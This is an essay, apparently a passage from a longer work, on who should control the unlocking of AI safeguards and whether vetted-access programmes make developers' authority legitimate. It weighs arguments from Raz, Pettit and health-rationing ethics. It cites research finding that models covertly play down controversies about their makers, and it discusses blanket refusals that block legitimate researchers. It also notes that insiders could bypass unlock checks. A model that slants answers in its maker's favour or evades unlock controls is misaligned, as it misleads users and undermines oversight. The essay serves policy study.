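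The proposal covers verifying and enforcing rules on how people train and use AI, not custody of keys that lift a model's safeguards. But it could supply a missing part, a chip that checks signatures and lets a laboratory run an unlocked model on its own premises until a date the custodians set. Someone would first have to build such chips and show that a determined owner couldn't tamper with them.

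El Feghali and colleagues propose the design that most needs custodians. They acknowledge that real deployments will need "careful key management", but leave open who should hold the keys.

Suppose a developer asked five bodies to share control of a virology tier: a health ministry in Africa, a European research council, an American university, an association of biosafety officers and a patients' group. For a hosted model, any three could sign a permission that named the laboratory and expired after a year. One government would find it harder to capture this panel than Clipper's. The panel would also need staff to examine applications. Without them, five busy institutions might approve whatever the developer recommended and provide little check on it. Public funding would be better than payments from the developer, which would make the custodians less independent.

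### What custody leaves with the developer

Dividing a key among custodians doesn't change what it unlocks, so they have the most influence before training starts, when they can refuse to take part unless the developer publishes the contents of each tier and accepts changes to them. After the model is released, they can only threaten not to take part in the next one.

Custodians of an open-weight key can change the default only by publishing the key, which three of five could do. This would unlock the model for everyone, including people who never applied. It might be sensible once other public models had the same ability and the restriction no longer protected anybody. But publication is irreversible and opens the whole tier at once, so it would be a crude way to correct one bad rule.

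The developer would probably also choose the custodians. The attorney general named those for Clipper, and ICANN fills its own vacancies from volunteers. Even if every custodian is honest, a company is likely to pick people who broadly share its view of what is dangerous. It would help if outside bodies nominated the custodians for fixed terms and nobody could remove them for an unpopular decision. When a custodian left, the others could create new shares for a replacement without changing the secret. None of these measures would help with an open-weight model if the developer had kept the key.

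Someone has very likely held the whole key before it reaches the custodians, because a secret has to be created before it can be divided. Custodians can avoid this with a signing key by generating their shares jointly, so that no one ever knows the whole key. This isn't possible with a Tiered Language Model, because the developer must apply the key's rearrangement throughout training. The developer could delete the key in front of witnesses, as ICANN might, but the witnesses couldn't be sure that no other copy existed.

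Even after deleting every copy, the company could train another model without the lock, because it has the restricted data and the computers. With a hosted model it wouldn't need to retrain, because the signature check is part of its own software and an engineer could switch it off for a favoured customer. Nobody outside the company would see this, whereas millions of computers would reject a forged root key.

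Some unlocked access is unavoidable, because the company needs an unlocked copy to test how dangerous its model is and has to supply one to outside evaluators. Limiting what else the company does with that copy would require giving auditors continuing access to its servers and records, and a law or contract that penalises any unlocking the custodians have not approved.

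## Whether exceptions for approved users can make a developer's authority legitimate

Published criteria, independent custodians and outside audits could lead a developer to use its power more fairly, but they might not give it a right to that power. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, draws this lesson from social media in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. Meta set up an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post and gives reasons for its rulings. Abiri thinks such procedures can justify how a company moderates speech, but not how much power it has over speech.

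Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it really has that right. Abiri writes about the sociological sense. The legitimacy objection is normative, so a programme could be popular with everyone and still not answer it.

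Buchanan and Keohane also hold that legitimacy requires less than justice. People who disagree about the best rules can still have reason to support an institution that makes tolerable ones, because the alternative may be no working institution. A developer could therefore have the right to decide where a safeguard goes even if it chooses the wrong place, and choosing the correct place would not by itself give it that right.

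### The case that approval is enough

On the most favourable view of vetted access, a safeguard wrongs someone only when it stops them from doing something they have good reason to do. A vaccine laboratory has such a reason, so it can fairly complain about a general ban until the developer exempts it. The people still under the ban have no good reason to want it lifted, so they have lost nothing they were entitled to.

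The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives this view some support in *The Problem of Authority*. On his "service conception", an authority is justified when people who follow its instructions are more likely to do what they have reason to do than if they relied on their own judgment. For example, a walker on a glacier has reason to obey a guide who knows where the crevasses are. The reasons that count include moral ones, so a rule against helping poisoners can pass the test even if someone resents it.

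A blanket refusal fails this test for a virologist, because following it would keep her from valuable work. It may pass for most other people, who have no use for the answer and can't judge how dangerous it is. On Raz's account, an authority can be justified over one person and not over another. A well-run access programme would closely match this difference by lifting the refusal for people like the virologist and keeping it for most others.

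The argument assumes that everyone with a good reason gets approved, but the independent researcher can't get beyond Anthropic's lowest tier. Also, Raz's theory is about instructions that people can choose to obey, so it fits a usage policy better than a tamper-resistant safeguard, which doesn't give the user that choice.

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition, gives the best reply. That tradition goes back to ancient Rome and defines freedom as not depending on a master's will. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone is dominated in a choice if another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will, even if that agent never does. He imagines a worker who can say anything at election time, but only because the employer, who could fire the worker for speaking out, permits it.

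Pettit gives a historical example in Persuasion, an online magazine. In the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on its American colonies, but declared that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists objected to having even a "kindly boss". Similarly, a firm with Mythos access is much better off than before, but it still depends on Anthropic's permission.

Under Pettit's theory, though, not every safeguard is objectionable. He thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, the choices people need in order to flourish in their society. His examples include communicating, managing one's own affairs and entering contracts, and he says the list changes with technology. Everyone must be able to exercise these liberties at the same time, which rules out a liberty to get instructions for mass murder. A penetration tester whose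 competitors all have Mythos may not be able to earn a living without it, so she has a stronger claim to access than a biology teacher, who can probably flourish without it.

Whether a refusal is interference is also debatable. For Pettit, interference means removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening to do one of these. A shop that never stocked a product hasn't removed an option, but a company that cancels an approval takes away one the user had, and a developer that locks the weights on someone's own computer comes close to doing so.

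Pettit's argument implies that developers should make access secure. People have enough security, he suggests, when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. An approved user with a right to notice, reasons and an independent appeal could criticise the company in public without worrying about losing her account. Approving more users without these rights would only increase the number of people with that worry.

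Niko Kolodny, the philosopher Pettit is answering, thinks the deeper wrong is for one person to rank below another. In Pettit's summary, Kolodny holds that only individual people can rank above or below each other in this sense, so nobody can be a company's inferior. But a person can be inferior to other people who have more power or status. Exceptions for approved users could therefore create a new grievance, for instance if a skilled freelancer regularly has to defer to less skilled people whose employer has approval.

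### The case that exceptions only move the power

Someone has to decide who counts as a trusted user, so critics can say that vetted access changes the form of a developer's power or who holds it, without justifying that power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Roman republicans distinguished *dominium*, domination by private parties, from *imperium*, domination by the state. When the US Commerce Department took control of access to Mythos 5 in June, it replaced private domination with state domination, and a customer who lost access overnight had no more say than before.

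Defenders can answer that any rule with exceptions needs someone to apply it, including rules that nobody considers illegitimate, and that legitimacy depends on the conditions under which they do so. Norman Daniels and James Sabin worked out such conditions for American health insurers, which are unelected and have to refuse some patients treatment. *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* traces their proposal to a 1997 article on the insurers' "legitimacy problem". Daniels and Sabin thought that patients who disagree about who should get an expensive drug might still accept a fair way of deciding.

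They set four conditions, which *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* explains through the case of a Ugandan hospital:

- **Relevance:** the decision rests on evidence and principles that fair-minded people can agree are relevant.
- **Publicity:** the public can see both the decision and the reasons for it.
- **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge a decision, and the institution can change it in response.
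- **Enforcement:** voluntary or public regulation ensures that the institution meets the other three conditions.

An insurer has to ration money, but letting one more person use a hosted model costs an AI developer little, so the developer restricts access mainly to limit risk. The relevant reasons for its decisions are therefore how much harm and how much good an applicant might do. Wanting to keep a useful tool from a rival would not be a relevant reason.

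Anthropic's cybersecurity programme has published criteria, most of which are relevant, but it has no appeals process and no outside enforcement. Anthropic could add both without holding an election, so this standard is practical as well as demanding.

Critics of Daniels and Sabin complain that the two don't say who decides which people are "fair-minded". *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* describes how this problem arose in Israel, where the committee that advises on publicly funded treatments refused to admit representatives of patients' organisations. The main argument committee members gave in interviews was that these representatives would be biased. A court agreed that patients should have representation but ruled against the organisations because it thought patients already had some.

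Ontario's scheme for managing hospital waiting times had a related weakness because it consulted experts but not the public. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* concludes that there was no way of knowing whether the public would have chosen the same reasons as the experts. Security professionals can say which certificates are hard to earn, but they have no special insight into how much risk a hospital's patients should bear so that more testers can work freely.

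Buchanan and Keohane wrote about the legitimacy of bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), which make rules for people who can't vote them out. They thought a worldwide democracy was unrealistic, so they proposed a standard with three parts. First, democratic states should give their continuing consent. Second, the institution should avoid serious injustice, provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and behave as it says it does. Third, it should give outsiders enough information to challenge its goals and the terms on which it is accountable, including whom it must answer to.

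Keohane later adapted these standards to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public. Unlike international bodies, AI companies seek profit and were not created by treaty. But both make rules for people in many countries who share no legislature, and Keohane's adapted standards suit that problem better than a demand for a world vote.

Buchanan and Keohane's standard of legitimacy would let a company hold some power over access for now, if no feasible alternative would do much better. It would also make secrecy count against the company. They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, which entitles the buyer to assume the worst. An AI company has security reasons to withhold applicants' names, but those reasons don't cover how many people it rejects, why it rejects them, or how often it later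 finds it was wrong.

By this standard, giving the power to one democratic government would not be enough. Buchanan and Keohane warn that democracies tend to disregard foreigners' interests, and that accountability to rich states may harm the world's poorest people. A laboratory in Malawi, for example, could fare worse under an agency that answers to American voters than under a company that wants customers abroad.

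### The case that some safeguards need less consent

Another argument is that legitimacy depends on what the safeguard covers. Almost everyone wants models to refuse help with weapons of mass destruction, and the subject requires expertise that most people lack. But people reasonably disagree about some moral and political questions, and no expert can settle those for them. A developer might therefore need far less consent to block a nerve agent recipe than to decide how a model handles abortion.

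Raz's theory supports this distinction by adding the condition that an authority is legitimate only on matters where acting correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Someone who works with toxins wants above all to avoid killing anyone, so it makes sense to defer to an expert. But when people choose a religion or a political party, they value making up their own minds, even if they sometimes choose badly. Being wise does not give a company's staff the authority to make those choices for users.

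Hazard safeguards also need less consent for a simpler reason: anyone may decline to help with a killing. A shopkeeper doesn't need a mandate to refuse to sell an axe to a man shouting threats, and a company is in a similar position when its hosted model refuses a clearly dangerous request. The comparison is weaker when the company blocks thousands of innocent people to stop one attacker.

Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz's account is incomplete because the soundness of a democratic decision's results can't fully explain its authority. If he is right, a company's biology rules would lack a source of authority that a legislature's would have, even if the rules were identical. The company might still be justified in applying its rules in the meantime, but it would have no good reason to resist when a legislature wanted to take over.

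The main difficulty is that somebody has to decide which safeguards are about hazards. SudoLM's medical test treated prescription drugs as restricted knowledge, and a government can describe criticism of its leaders as a security threat. The distinction still works for clear cases. In less clear cases, calling something a hazard should oblige the developer to give reasons and hear challenges.

### The case that users can go elsewhere

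A developer could say that it needs no mandate because it governs nobody. Users who dislike its refusals can choose another supplier, including one that publishes open weights. Republican theory offers some support for this argument, since Pettit has treated exchange in a competitive market as a clear example of freedom from domination. A customer who can easily leave isn't at any one seller's mercy.

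That reasoning fails if all the sellers impose the same restriction. Bryan's *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* discusses the claim that workers have "no reasonable alternative" to selling their labour to capitalists. A worker may be able to leave any particular employer but still have to work for another. Likewise, a virologist can switch from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's, but both companies restrict sensitive biology and want to know who employs her. Buchanan and Keohane similarly doubt that a weak state's consent to WTO membership is voluntary, because staying out would harm it too much.

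Users also need to know about a problem before they can switch suppliers to avoid it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some companies' models tend to play down controversies about the company that made them. Users couldn't detect this in normal conversation, and only medium- to large-scale statistical tests revealed it. A refusal is at least visible when the user gets a notice, but users won't switch because of a slant they haven't noticed. The researchers advise journalists working on politically sensitive topics to use models from more than one company, or none. Competition therefore gives users the least protection on the contested questions where a company's authority is weakest.

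The philosopher Seth Lazar's work suggests that users in such cases are owed an explanation. He uses the term "automatic authorities" for systems that largely determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options will be. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* reports his argument that whoever designs and deploys them owes the public enough explanation for a reasonable person to judge whether the power over them is legitimate. Customers also need such explanations to decide whether to leave for another developer, because they have to see policies to compare them.

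Finally, customers' ability to switch suppliers doesn't protect people who aren't customers. A ransomware attack on a hospital can harm patients whichever chatbot they use, and a supplier might attract business by having the weakest safeguards. Competition can reduce the developer's power over its users, but other people still have an interest in what the model will do for those users.

### The programmes lift the safeguards that are easiest to justify

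OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes cover cybersecurity and biology. None of the programmes examined in earlier sections lets an applicant lift a model's restrictions on contested moral or political questions. If those are the restrictions that most need consent, vetted access mostly addresses the less serious part of the complaint.

Businesses and users can already override many of a model's defaults, so some contested behaviour can change without a vetting programme. This is a better answer than vetting, but it doesn't cover the rules that only the company can change.

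The closest thing to a vetted exception to a model's usual values is a model built for a particular customer. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, notes that Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised ones "don't fully fit" it. The company told *Time* magazine that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution. Abiri suspects that no published rules may apply to them. Anthropic can evidently vary a model's values for a chosen customer, but the military negotiated its terms in a contract, and there is no application process for others, such as a school or a charity.

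Companies could not close this gap just by adding a third programme. Vetting makes sense when the danger of an answer depends on who receives it, as with a working exploit. Criticism of a political party is no more dangerous when a bus driver reads it than when a professor does. A programme that checked readers' credentials before showing them such criticism would in effect license political speech, and would be worse than the restriction it lifted.

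Vetting does suit some requests about politics. A researcher who trains software to detect extremist propaganda may need realistic samples, which a recruiter could also use. The company's reason to refuse then depends on who is asking, so it could reasonably approve the researcher. Whether vetting is suitable therefore depends on the reason for the safeguard, which can differ between requests on the same subject.

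If a refusal doesn't depend on who is asking, the remedy has to be a different default or a choice that everyone can make. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried one way of choosing a default by inviting a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a model. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly 50% and put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on them showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and did equally well on tests of language and reasoning.

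Abiri complains that the constitution Anthropic published in 2026 doesn't mention this experiment. He also thinks that such a thorough document can discourage public debate by seeming to resolve questions that should stay open. The experiment shows that consultation is feasible and changes the result, but it falls well short of a mandate, since 1,000 Americans can't speak for users in dozens of countries.

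Exceptions for approved users still address one part of the objection, which is that some restrictions are hard to undo. On open-weight models, the safeguards most likely to become permanent are those on scientific hazards. An exception would be very valuable to a virologist whose only alternative was a model that no one could unlock.

### Whether exceptions make the default harder to change

One objection to exceptions for approved users is that they protect a bad default by satisfying the people who could have changed it. A developer's most effective critics are those who understand its safeguards, lose the most from them and have the standing to be heard, and they are also the most likely to get approval. Once a security firm has access to Mythos, it has less reason to campaign against the classifiers on the public model, and it may even benefit if its smaller competitors still face them.

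Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors, and suggest that this kind of accountability may "perpetuate the defects of the institution". An AI company that listens carefully to approved users could likewise become very responsive, but mainly to them. OpenAI showed signs of this when it responded to researchers' complaints about refusals by offering a more permissive model only to approved organisations.

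Supporters of exceptions reply that they produce evidence that can lead a developer to change the default restrictions. Without exceptions, a developer knows how many requests it blocks but learns little about what people would have done with the answers. Approved users can show that a blocked technique is routine in their field, or that the model's answer adds nothing to a textbook, while critics without access have to guess. Some approved users will also keep criticizing those restrictions, because they teach students or work with people who aren't approved.

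If 500 vetted laboratories use a model for a year without misusing it, that is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone had it, because the developer chose those laboratories for being unlikely to misuse it. Their use gives much better evidence of how useful or dangerous the model's answers are, which doesn't depend on the testers' honesty. Such evidence can also support stricter rules, as the British tests that reached real targets did.

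Whether the evidence helps the public depends on who sees it. The developer holds the records and can keep them private, so the exceptions may inform its own decisions without helping anyone to challenge them. Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to release information to outside critics as well as to the people they already answer to. Timing also matters. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* notes that publishing a committee's deliberations is worthwhile only while the topic is still relevant. An annual report would often come too late for a model that will be replaced in a few months.

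Someone must also be responsible for acting on the evidence. Daniels and Sabin tie policy revision to appeals, and *Integrating health technology assessment and the right to health* observes that this makes policy change depend on the people who appeal. In an access programme, those people are rejected applicants, who mostly want an exception for themselves. The same article finds an alternative in *Mazibuko*, a South African judgment that treats revising policy when needed as part of the government's constitutional obligation, whether or not anyone has appealed.

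A developer could adopt a similar duty by reviewing each safeguard on a fixed date. It would publish the approved users' evidence before the review and would have to justify keeping the safeguard for everyone else. A biology teacher without approved access would be useful on the review panel, since she would have no access to lose.
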